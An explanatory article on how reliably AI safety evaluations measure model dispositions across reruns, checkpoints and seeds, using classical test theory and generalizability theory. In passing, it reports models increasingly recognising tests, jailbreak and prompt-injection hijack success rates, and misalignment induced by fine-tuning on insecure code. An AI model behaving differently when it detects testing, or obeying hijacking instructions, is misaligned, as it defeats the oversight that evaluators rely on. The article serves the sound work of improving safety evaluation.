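# How stable measured model dispositions are across checkpoints and reruns

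## What is measured, and why a score can change

A language model's disposition is its tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing a request, deceiving a user or seeking resources, expressed as a rate under stated conditions. AI developers and outside testers measure dispositions by giving a model many prompts, labelling each answer and counting how many show the behaviour. The count can change when someone gives the same model the prompts again, tests a slightly later version, or retrains the model from scratch. Psychologists have dealt with a similar problem in people since the early twentieth century, and most of the tools for it come from them.

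Suppose a developer saves a copy of a model during training and tests it on 200 prompts. A judge, which is a person or (more often) a second language model that labels the answers, marks 8 of them as misaligned, or 4%. The developer then tests the next saved copy and gets 14, or 7%. The model may have become worse, but because a language model chooses each word by a weighted random draw, the same copy could easily give 8 bad answers in one run and 14 in the next. The judge may also have been stricter with borderline answers the second time. With another 200 prompts on the same theme, the order of the two copies might be reversed. Wording alone can change the results substantially. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, recounts a case in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that researchers had found in language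 models.

A score can also change because the model itself has changed. Neighbouring checkpoints can differ slightly in either direction with no lasting trend (checkpoint noise), or training can cause a lasting shift in the disposition (drift). A later checkpoint may also behave differently because it has become better at recognising tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use.

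Test conditions sometimes change without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report released with the two models, says that the testing company Gray Swan found some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. It also says that the new model may distort a user's intent slightly more often when it passes instructions to helper agents, but that changes to instructions and safeguards may explain the rise without any change in the model.

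### Training stages, checkpoints and seeds

A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model's predictions are wrong. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on a chosen set of examples. Preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the outputs that people prefer. Further reinforcement learning uses tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. A disposition can change at any of these stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. If they test ten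 versions with a noisy test and keep the one with the highest score, their choice partly reflects luck.

A checkpoint is the saved weights at one point in training. Anthropic and some other developers call this a "snapshot", and Anthropic tested snapshots throughout post-training as well as the final one. A training run is one training of a model from start to finish. Each run involves chance because the weights start from random values and the training examples arrive in shuffled order. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, and a second kind of seed fixes the random draws when a finished model answers. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. For five of the runs, they also kept 28 checkpoints each from during training. This one recipe produced 165 sets of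 weights, and a researcher could have tested any of them as "the" model.

Checkpoints of one run can differ in ways that matter for safety. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can make a model misaligned in areas far from programming, and saved a checkpoint every 5 steps over 40 steps. In 5 of the 7 combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had already reached at least 90% of the task performance with no statistically significant loss of alignment. An evaluator's verdict on one of these runs would have depended on which checkpoint they tested. The training data were harmful by design, and ordinary post-training does not necessarily change a model so abruptly.

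### Propensity and dangerous-capability evaluations

A propensity evaluation tests what a checkpoint tends to do, while a dangerous-capability evaluation tests which harmful tasks it can do when given help to perform at its best. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), capabilities determine which harms are possible, but estimating how likely those harms are also requires knowing the system's propensity to use those capabilities.

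Capability tests and propensity tests can give different results for the same model. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives models simulated dangerous tools and records whether they use them. Under pressure the models often did, although they could not have carried out the real actions unaided. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes both kinds of test for a single model. On a virology test, the model scored 23.8% (95% confidence interval ±6.2 points), against 22.0% for human experts. The report's only propensity assessment measures whether the model's statements contradict what it knows.

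Errors affect capability and propensity evaluations differently. A capability evaluation measures roughly the best a model can do, so a clumsy prompt or poor agent software will usually lower the score, and the evaluator can respond by helping the model more and keeping the best result. For this purpose, developers often test a version of the model without safeguards, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only". A propensity evaluation has no such maximum to look for. Rewording a prompt may raise or lower the measured rate of deception, and neither rate is more correct unless the evaluator has specified which conditions of use the rate is meant to describe.

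Methods for measuring propensities are also less developed than those for measuring capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that capability testing is moving from raw scores towards estimates of an underlying ability, while most propensity figures are still simple aggregates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the science of evaluating either "not fully mature" and says current tests are insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

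### True score, error and reliability

Classical test theory, the oldest of the psychologists' tools, treats every observed score as a sum:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The true score is the average that endless repetitions of equivalent tests would give. The theory assumes that the error averages zero and has no correlation with the true score. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that nearly all AI evaluations rely on this model without stating it, since they report a plain average over questions and take it for the model's ability. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things measured:

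reliability = variance of T / variance of X

If a set of models has true rates of misaligned answers around 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the true variance is 4. Testing each model on 200 randomly drawn prompts adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, or a variance of about 2.4. The observed variance is therefore about 6.4, and the reliability is 4/6.4, or about 0.63. With 800 prompts, the error variance falls to about 0.6 and the reliability rises to 4/4.6, or about 0.87. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out, gives the same answer directly. Under this formula, a test k times as long has reliability kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of the original test.

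For comparison, Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual benchmark for established human instruments. One well-validated personality inventory reaches 0.76 to 0.84 when people retake it after eight weeks. Low reliability also limits what a score can predict, because the score's correlation with any other quantity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A score with a reliability of 0.63, for example, can correlate at most 0.79 with the rate of misbehaviour in real use, even if that rate is measured perfectly.

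A test's reliability depends partly on how much the models being tested differ, though it is easy to mistake for a fixed property of the test. Suppose the developer uses the same 200-prompt test on neighbouring checkpoints, whose true rates have a standard deviation of only half a point. The true variance is now 0.25, the error variance is still about 2.4, and reliability falls to roughly 0.09. The test is as precise as before, but the checkpoints are much more alike than the models were. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same mistake with AI judges. The set of responses largely determined a coefficient of 0.52 that looked like the judge's reliability, and a judge that made no errors would have received the same value.

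A more serious problem is that errors may not average out. Jo and Wilson model an AI system's score with extra terms for the phrasing of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context, each of which can consistently push the score up or down. A benchmark normally contains only one phrasing of each question, so asking it a thousand times reduces the random error but not the effect of the phrasing.

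Two later ideas address what the classical model leaves out. Generalizability theory replaces the single error term with a separate term for each facet, meaning each condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt, the judge or the agent software. Measurement invariance holds when models with the same underlying disposition get the same distribution of scores, whichever checkpoint they come from.

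### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model is in some respects much easier to retest than a person. Someone who retakes a questionnaire may remember their earlier answers or may have changed since, and psychologists can't fully separate these effects from the unreliability of the test. A model keeps no memory between reruns unless someone adds one. Its weights can stay frozen, and an evaluator with access to them can make identical copies and test them thousands of times. Lin (2026) writes in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that test-retest reliability for such a system describes the variation in the model's own answers, rather than the stability of a trait over time, as it does in people.

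Lin lists treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants as a common statistical error. The completions are 1,000 answers from one participant, so they give no information about how a second participant would behave.

In other respects a model is a worse test subject than a person. Human personality tends to change slowly, but a developer can replace a model overnight, sometimes without announcing it, and evidence of reliability from the old version then no longer applies. Lin's review describes language models as "simultaneously more and less stable than biological systems" because they are rigid when conditions stay fixed but too sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter.

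Whether a second test is a retest depends on what counts as the same subject. A psychologist who tests someone in March and again in September knows that it is the same person. For AI systems, *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent ways to draw the boundary of a "self", including the weights, a single running instance, a lineage of versions, and a character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) weighs the view that the individual is one stretch of activity against the view that it is a persona, which the same weights can bring back in many separate conversations. Evaluators can run their tests without settling this, but if they call the 4% and the 7% a "retest", they assume that the two checkpoints are one subject, when they could equally be two.

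The boundary is even harder to draw for commercial products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, which used hidden instructions to try to hijack the model during coding tasks, 9.26% of attack attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. However, a safety filter had sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 handled itself. The 9.26% rate is therefore a fair description of how the product performed in that test, but it poorly describes the new weights.

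### Checkpoint, run or recipe

Whether a score supports a claim depends on whether the claim is about a trained model, the training run that produced it, or the training procedure in general. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the trained "artifact" from the "procedure", and warn that results from one artifact may not hold for the procedure. Safety evaluation also needs claims about the run, because developers often want to know how a model will change as a particular run continues.

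| Claim about | Example | Counts as error | Counts as a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint | These weights give misaligned answers to 7% of prompts of this kind | Sampling noise, judge errors, choice of prompts | Anything that distinguishes these weights from others, including checkpoint noise |
| This training run | The last stage of this run made the model more misaligned | Sampling noise, judge errors, choice of prompts, checkpoint noise | Drift within the run |
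| The training recipe | This data and this method produce models with a rate near 7% | Sampling noise, judge errors, choice of prompts, checkpoint noise, the seed | Differences between recipes |

Whether the three-point gap counts as a finding or as noise therefore depends on the claim being made. If the developer is about to release the second checkpoint, it doesn't matter whether checkpoint noise or drift raised that checkpoint's true rate, since users will get those weights either way. But to learn whether last week's training data did damage, the developer has to tell checkpoint noise from drift, and two checkpoints are too few for that.

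A claim about a training recipe requires evidence from more than one run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models on a shared set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, and recorded how often each prompt succeeded against each model. These success rates correlated at 0.984 between two copies of the same pretraining run that differed only in the seed of their safety training, and at 0.811 between models that had different pretraining seeds but the same data and safety training. Which jailbreaks work therefore depends considerably on the particular run. However, a correlation ignores any uniform rise or fall in these rates, so the overall refusal rate could be more or less stable across seeds than this pattern.

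Training with several seeds covers only part of what people tend to mean by a recipe. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that a family of models includes every variation in the training settings, so changing the seed alone samples "a small biased slice" of it. Most developers of large models use only one seed. *Pythia* (2023), which presents a suite of openly available models for research on training, reports training one copy of each model after estimating that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars.

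## Rerunning an unchanged model

The most basic check on a measured disposition is to repeat the test with the same weights. The evaluator keeps the prompts, sampling settings and judge the same, starts every prompt in a fresh conversation, and collects a second, independent set of answers. Because the model is unchanged, any difference between the two sets is error. The evaluator then compares the labels prompt by prompt, as well as the total rate of bad answers. Labels on single prompts usually change far more than the total rate does.

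### Stable totals, unstable prompts

Suppose that 25 of the developer's 200 prompts each draw a misaligned answer 40% of the time, and the other 175 never do. The expected total is 10 bad answers, or 5%. If p is a prompt's probability of a bad answer, the total varies between reruns with a standard deviation of

√(sum of p(1 − p) over all prompts) = √(25 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 2.4 answers

or 1.2 percentage points. About 70% of reruns give a total between 8 and 12. However, each of the 25 unsteady prompts has a 48% chance, 2p(1 − p), of getting different labels in two runs. About 12 prompts therefore change label, and only about four of the first run's ten bad answers recur. The total holds steady because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel.

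A second model might also have a 5% failure rate but fail on the same ten prompts every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency, points out that developers can target failures that always fall on the same tasks, but not failures that fall on different tasks each time. Any difference in the second model's total also means that something has changed, whereas the first model would show a gap as wide as the one between 8 and 14 bad answers in about one in nine pairs of reruns, even when nothing has changed.

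Simple percentage agreement hides most of this. In the first model, 94% of prompts get the same label twice, mainly because 175 of them never fail. Two runs that each scattered ten failures at random would already agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

In this example, kappa equals the reliability of a single sample as a measurement of prompts rather than models. One run therefore gives a fair estimate of the overall rate but does not reliably identify which prompts cause the behavior.

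### How often refusals flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind on refusals. Four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts under 20 sampling configurations (five seeds at each of four temperatures). Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word). At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 configurations.

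The flip rates in that range count a prompt as flipped if even one of its 20 answers gets a different label, so they don't mean that a second run would contradict the first on a quarter of prompts. A prompt with a 5% chance of a different label each time would flip in 64% of such tests. Larsen also counts prompts on which fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, and these made up 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts. Some of the instability comes from the middle category, partial compliance. Treating it as refusal cuts the average flip rate from 24.9% to 11.4%, while treating it as compliance cuts the rate to 17.8%.

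The unstable prompts were mostly those where it is unclear whether the model should refuse. In Larsen's breakdown by topic, 89% of requests for copyrighted material fell below the 16-out-of-20 line, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Changing the mix of topics could therefore make the same model look more or less stable.

More prompts flipped at higher temperatures, from between 5% and 12% across five seeds at temperature 0 to between 13% and 24% at temperature 1. Temperature can also change a model's failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, while the rates of three other models barely changed. A test at temperature 0 can therefore give the wrong failure rate for a product that runs at a higher temperature.

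### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token. In Larsen's runs at this setting, Llama 3.1 8B produced five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

The cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition, so the number of other users can slightly change the model's scores for possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the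 rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the effect on a large model. At temperature 0, 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model.

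Such reversals are rare at any single step but add up over a whole answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's token choices for single requests and for batches of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices changed, all of them near-ties. In a separate test on mathematics problems, however, 53.8% of complete answers differed somewhere. Batch size had no effect on texts of 512 tokens but did affect texts of 384, so an evaluator who checked only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

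Small differences have more room to grow when a model reasons at length before answering. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. The standard deviation was about 1 point on a set of 500 questions, and 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation on both. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit arithmetic when reporting a single run at temperature 0, and otherwise several runs at a higher temperature.

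Running a model several times at the temperature used in practice measures a disposition better than making its output exactly repeatable. Exact repeatability helps with finding bugs, but it does not show how often the model would give a different answer.

### Agents and their environments

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, so its results can vary for more reasons. A website may time out in one run and respond in the next, and one different choice early on can lead to a different outcome. A Princeton University report covers 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs of each task. The same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. From early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

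*ReasonBENCH*, a benchmark that repeats reasoning tests many times, found that results often varied enough between runs to change how models ranked. Larger models within a family were more stable, so Larsen's flip rates may be too high for the biggest models, which Larsen's study did not test. Both the Princeton work and *ReasonBENCH* mainly measure task success, and an agent's misbehaviour could recur across runs more or less often than its successes do.

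A second run is a true retest only if the evaluator restores the agent's files, accounts and memory to their starting state. To isolate the model's own variation, the evaluator can also replay recorded tool responses for as long as the agent makes the same calls. Live tools are more appropriate for a claim about a product in use, and the measurement should include their failures.

### The judge's share of the noise

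Rerunning the whole test mixes changes in the model's answers with changes in the judge's labels. An evaluator can isolate the judge's changes by having it label the same answers again. Larsen could do this for prompts where all five answers at temperature 0 were identical, since any difference in their labels had to come from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5, so it caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0.

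That judge ran at its provider's default temperature of 1, and evaluators can use such a default without noticing. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider applied a default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed between pass and fail. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer let users set a temperature, so evaluators who use them as judges can't apply this remedy.

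Seven borderline items are weak evidence about a whole test, where most answers are easier to label. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier retests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Averaging removes much of this noise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread of its scores for one answer rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, yet its average scores matched the intended ranking equally well at every temperature (a correlation of about 0.88). The answers were fairly easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Two neighbouring checkpoints would be much harder to tell apart.

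### How many samples per prompt

The Spearman–Brown formula for longer tests also applies to repeated samples. It gives the reliability of an average of k independent samples per prompt as kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one sample. The 25 unsteady prompts had a one-sample reliability of 0.37. If we round this to 0.40, averaging five samples gives (5 × 0.40) / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 2.0/2.6, or 0.77, and averaging twenty gives 8.0/8.6, or 0.93. Going from one sample to five therefore adds 0.37, while going from five to twenty adds only 0.16. The formula assumes that errors are independent across samples, so it fails if, for example, the server returns a stored copy of an earlier answer.

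In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire repeatedly to three models and two agent systems. They reported intraclass correlations, which measure how reliable repeated measurements are. For a single administration, these ranged from 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and for the average of several, from 0.91 to 0.99. The formula with k = 5 reproduces each increase to within rounding. When the prompt also described a situation, such as a divorce or a day at work, the single-administration figures fell to between 0.64 and 0.91.

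These coefficients probably overstate how repeatable safety test results would be. Yu and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.2, allowed only a number from 1 to 5 as an answer, and automatically reran trials that varied too much. A questionnaire also measures how a model describes itself, which may be more stable than how it responds to harmful requests.

For refusals, Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, and more at higher temperatures. The supporting evidence comes only from Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the majority label from one or three samples matched the majority label from all five seeds.

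| Temperature | One sample per prompt | Three samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

With all 20 configurations pooled, one sample matched the majority answer on 92.5% of prompts, three samples on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. These percentages are inflated because the samples count toward the majority they are compared with. Also, 83% of this model's answers were refusals, so labeling every prompt "refused" would probably have matched the majority on more than four-fifths of them.

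Broadwater argues that three samples per prompt are too few. The paper's method, accelerated prompt stress testing, is adapted from the stress testing of electronics and repeats the same prompt many times. Four models answered 90 prompts at temperature 0, first three times each and then 100 times. With three samples, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B had almost equal safety scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 samples, Gemma failed on 19.5% of answers and GPT-OSS on 7.8%.

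The number of samples cannot explain most of this contrast. A failure rate averaged over all prompts has the same expected value with three answers per prompt as with 100, and extra answers only make it more precise. The safety score also gives half credit to an answer that does not clearly refuse, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Applying the half-credit rule to the labels from the 100-sample runs gives scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. If answers vary independently, sampling noise in the three-sample scores has a standard deviation of less than 0.02, so the published scores are at least four standard deviations above these values. Something besides the number of samples, perhaps the way the judge applied the labels, must have differed between the two phases.

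Three samples were already enough to distinguish some of the models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the method, reports three-sample failure rates of 7% to 11% for three models and 31.9% for the fourth.

Broadwater's case is stronger for single prompts. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing three tries in a row. In the shorter paper, 81.7% of prompt-model combinations showed no failure in three samples, but with more samples, prompts that had looked safe often turned out to fail occasionally. The estimated failure rate for most prompts stabilized only after 20 to 50 samples, and even 100 answers without a failure would not rule out a rare one.

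The number of samples needed therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. One sample per prompt gives an unbiased overall rate, and three usually give the majority label at low temperature. Neither is enough to find the prompts on which a model fails occasionally, which matter for misuse because a user can ask again. Among prompt-model pairs where Larsen saw any full compliance, the median expected number of attempts before a harmful answer was two.

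### What repetition cannot fix

Repeated samples do not make up for having too few prompts. In the 200-prompt example, the error variance for a randomly drawn set of prompts is about 2.4 squared percentage points. About 1.5 of that is variation between reruns, and 0.9 comes from which prompts were drawn. Taking twenty samples per prompt cuts the 1.5 to less than 0.1 but does not change the 0.9, so the standard deviation of the error falls only from 1.5 points to about 1.0. Generalizability theory extends this division to other sources of error. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are a random draw from the situations of interest. Larsen's prompts were all direct requests for harmful help, so rerunning them would not show how the same models respond to disguised requests.

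A biased judge repeats its bias on every run. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 answers from Llama and Qwen 2.5. Llama 3.1 70B marked 5.6% as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku marked 8.3%. With so many answers, sampling noise is negligible, and rerunning either judge would mostly reproduce its figure. An evaluator needs careful human labels for some of the answers to learn which figure is closer to the truth, and Larsen's study lacks them. Errors in an answer key can also persist across reruns. Researchers at Princeton University found grading errors in a customer service benchmark that made agents look overconfident when they had correctly solved the task.

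The definition of failure can affect results more than either the sampling or the judge. Broadwater collected 9,000 answers each from Gemma and GPT-OSS at temperature 0. Gemma failed 4 times as often as GPT-OSS when only harmful answers counted as failures, 11 times as often when answers that did not clearly refuse also counted, and 2.5 times as often when incoherent text, which only GPT-OSS produced, was added as well.

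## Separating the sources of variation

Rerunning a test captures only part of the error in a score. With generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, evaluators can also measure how much error the choice of prompts, judge and agent software adds. An evaluator first runs a generalizability study (G-study), which varies several of these conditions in one test and estimates the variance from each. A decision study (D-study) then uses these estimates to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with more prompts or a second judge.

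### Objects and facets

The evaluator first decides what the scores should be used to compare, which is called the object of measurement. Differences between objects count as signal. For the developer in the running example, the objects are checkpoints. Prompts, samples, judges and agent software are facets, which contribute error.

Reliability can depend heavily on the object being ranked. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine agent benchmarks that ran models with different scaffolds, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. The scores ranked combinations of model and scaffold reliably, with coefficients of 0.935 to 0.994. For ranking the models alone, the same data gave coefficients of 0.148 to 0.841. If a model does well with just one scaffold, a customer who buys the pair still benefits, but the score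 misleads anyone who wants to know about the model itself.

The evaluator then decides which conditions are interchangeable. Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on using language models as raters, that a paraphrase that adds a new criterion is a different instrument rather than another version of the same prompt. In a test of deception, rewording the user's request might be acceptable, but adding a threat to shut the model down would probably change what the test measures.

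Facets can be crossed or nested. The developer crosses prompts with checkpoints by giving every checkpoint the same prompts. Samples are nested within each checkpoint-prompt pair, because the third answer to one prompt has no connection to the third answer to another. If each checkpoint received different prompts, prompts would be nested within checkpoints, and the developer couldn't tell a worse checkpoint from a harder set of prompts.

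A facet can also be random or fixed. Prompts are random if they represent a larger set that the evaluator could have used. A judge is fixed if the claim concerns only that judge's verdicts.

### Estimating the variances

Suppose the developer tests six checkpoints, spaced widely through post-training, on the same 200 prompts and collects five answers to each. One judge labels all 6,000 answers, with 100 for a misaligned answer and 0 for any other, so that averages are percentages. The theory treats each label as a sum:

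label = overall mean + checkpoint effect (c) + prompt effect (p) + checkpoint-by-prompt effect (cp) + sampling effect (s)

The prompt effect is large when a prompt draws bad answers from every checkpoint. The checkpoint-by-prompt interaction is large when a prompt draws bad answers from only some of them.

An analysis of variance gives a mean square for each source, which is the variance of that source's averages multiplied by the number of answers in each average. Each mean square also contains noise from the sources below it. To estimate the variance due to the source itself, the developer subtracts that noise and divides by the number of answers in each average.

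| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples (s) | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Checkpoint by prompt (cp) | 550 | (550 − 300) / 5 | 50 |
| Prompts (p) | 4,300 | (4,300 − 550) / (6 × 5) | 125 |
| Checkpoints (c) | 4,550 | (4,550 − 550) / (200 × 5) | 4 |

The variances are in squared percentage points. Checkpoints account for less than 1% of the variance in single answers, but the other three variances shrink when the developer averages over many answers.

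With real data, the subtraction can give a negative estimate when the true variance is small, even though a variance cannot be negative. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, follows the standard textbooks and sets such estimates to zero.

With only one answer per prompt, the developer could not separate the checkpoint-by-prompt variance from sampling noise. For a similar reason, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had each judge score every answer three times. But the service that relayed the requests returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the judges at first appeared to have no random error.

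Rates near zero cause another difficulty because the sampling variance of a yes-or-no label depends on the rate. A checkpoint with a 1% failure rate has less sampling noise than one with a 10% rate. Hardy and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the variances on the log-odds scale, but readers can then no longer interpret the results directly as percentage points.

### Relative and absolute error

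Two formulas turn the variances into the error of a checkpoint's average score. With n_p prompts and n_s samples per prompt, they are:

relative error variance = σ²(cp)/n_p + σ²(s)/(n_p × n_s)

absolute error variance = relative error variance + σ²(p)/n_p

Relative error is the right one for ranking checkpoints. An unusually provocative set of prompts raises every checkpoint's rate by about the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Absolute error includes this common shift, and it is the one to use when comparing a checkpoint with a fixed threshold. Each has its own reliability coefficient:

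generalizability coefficient = σ²(c) / (σ²(c) + relative error variance)

dependability coefficient = σ²(c) / (σ²(c) + absolute error variance)

For the developer's test, the relative error variance is 50/200 + 300/1,000 = 0.55, so the generalizability coefficient is 4/4.55, or 0.88. The absolute error variance is 0.55 + 125/200 = 1.175, so the dependability coefficient is 4/5.175, or 0.77. A D-study applies the same formulas to other numbers of prompts and samples.

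| Design for each checkpoint | Answers | Relative error variance | Generalizability | Absolute error variance | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 prompts, 1 sample | 200 | 1.75 | 0.70 | 2.38 | 0.63 |
| 200 prompts, 5 samples | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| 50 prompts, 20 samples | 1,000 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 3.80 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 sample | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

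The 0.63 in the top row is the reliability that classical theory gave for 200 randomly drawn prompts. Giving every checkpoint the same 200 prompts raises the reliability of rankings to 0.70 without extra testing, but it doesn't improve the reliability of judging whether a checkpoint meets a threshold.

For a decision based on a threshold, the absolute error is more useful than the dependability coefficient. Suppose a developer's policy requires a misalignment rate below 5%, and a checkpoint tested on 200 prompts with five samples scores 4%. The absolute error has a standard deviation of √1.175, or about 1.1 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 6%, and the result doesn't establish that the checkpoint meets the limit. The coefficient would rise if the other five checkpoints differed more from one another, but that wouldn't affect whether this one passes.

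The coefficients also depend on the variance between checkpoints, which the developer has estimated from only six checkpoints. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for that variance runs from about 1.2 to 27, and the generalizability coefficient could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.98. Anand had the same problem with 42 systems. The uncertainty in the variance between systems was more than 100% of the estimate. The smallest detectable difference between two systems does not depend on that variance, however, and was known to within about 7%.

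### When more prompts stop helping

So far the developer has used one judge. If the judges are a random facet, the relative error gains a checkpoint-by-judge term, σ²(cj)/n_j, for judges who are harder on some checkpoints than on others. The number of prompts does not appear in it. With a single judge, the generalizability coefficient therefore cannot exceed

σ²(c) / (σ²(c) + σ²(cj))

however many prompts the developer adds.

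Anand measured this limit for language models that rate the quality of answers from 0 to 5, using 350,000 judgments. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversation tasks, the limit for one judge was 0.600 when the panel included all nine judges. It rose to 0.798 when the panel included only the six current models, which excluded a judge chosen for being weak, among others. The measured reliability of a benchmark therefore depends partly on which judges the researcher accepts. When the judges instead chose the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

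Scaffolds impose a similar limit. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10. On one web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

Repeating runs of one judge with one prompt does not reveal how much ratings vary across judges and prompt wordings. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated ratings of learners' English, such runs agree at about 0.93. When other judges and prompt wordings count as equally acceptable, the coefficient for a single rating is 0.74. Five runs of the same judge and prompt raise it only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two judges and two prompts raise it to 0.88.

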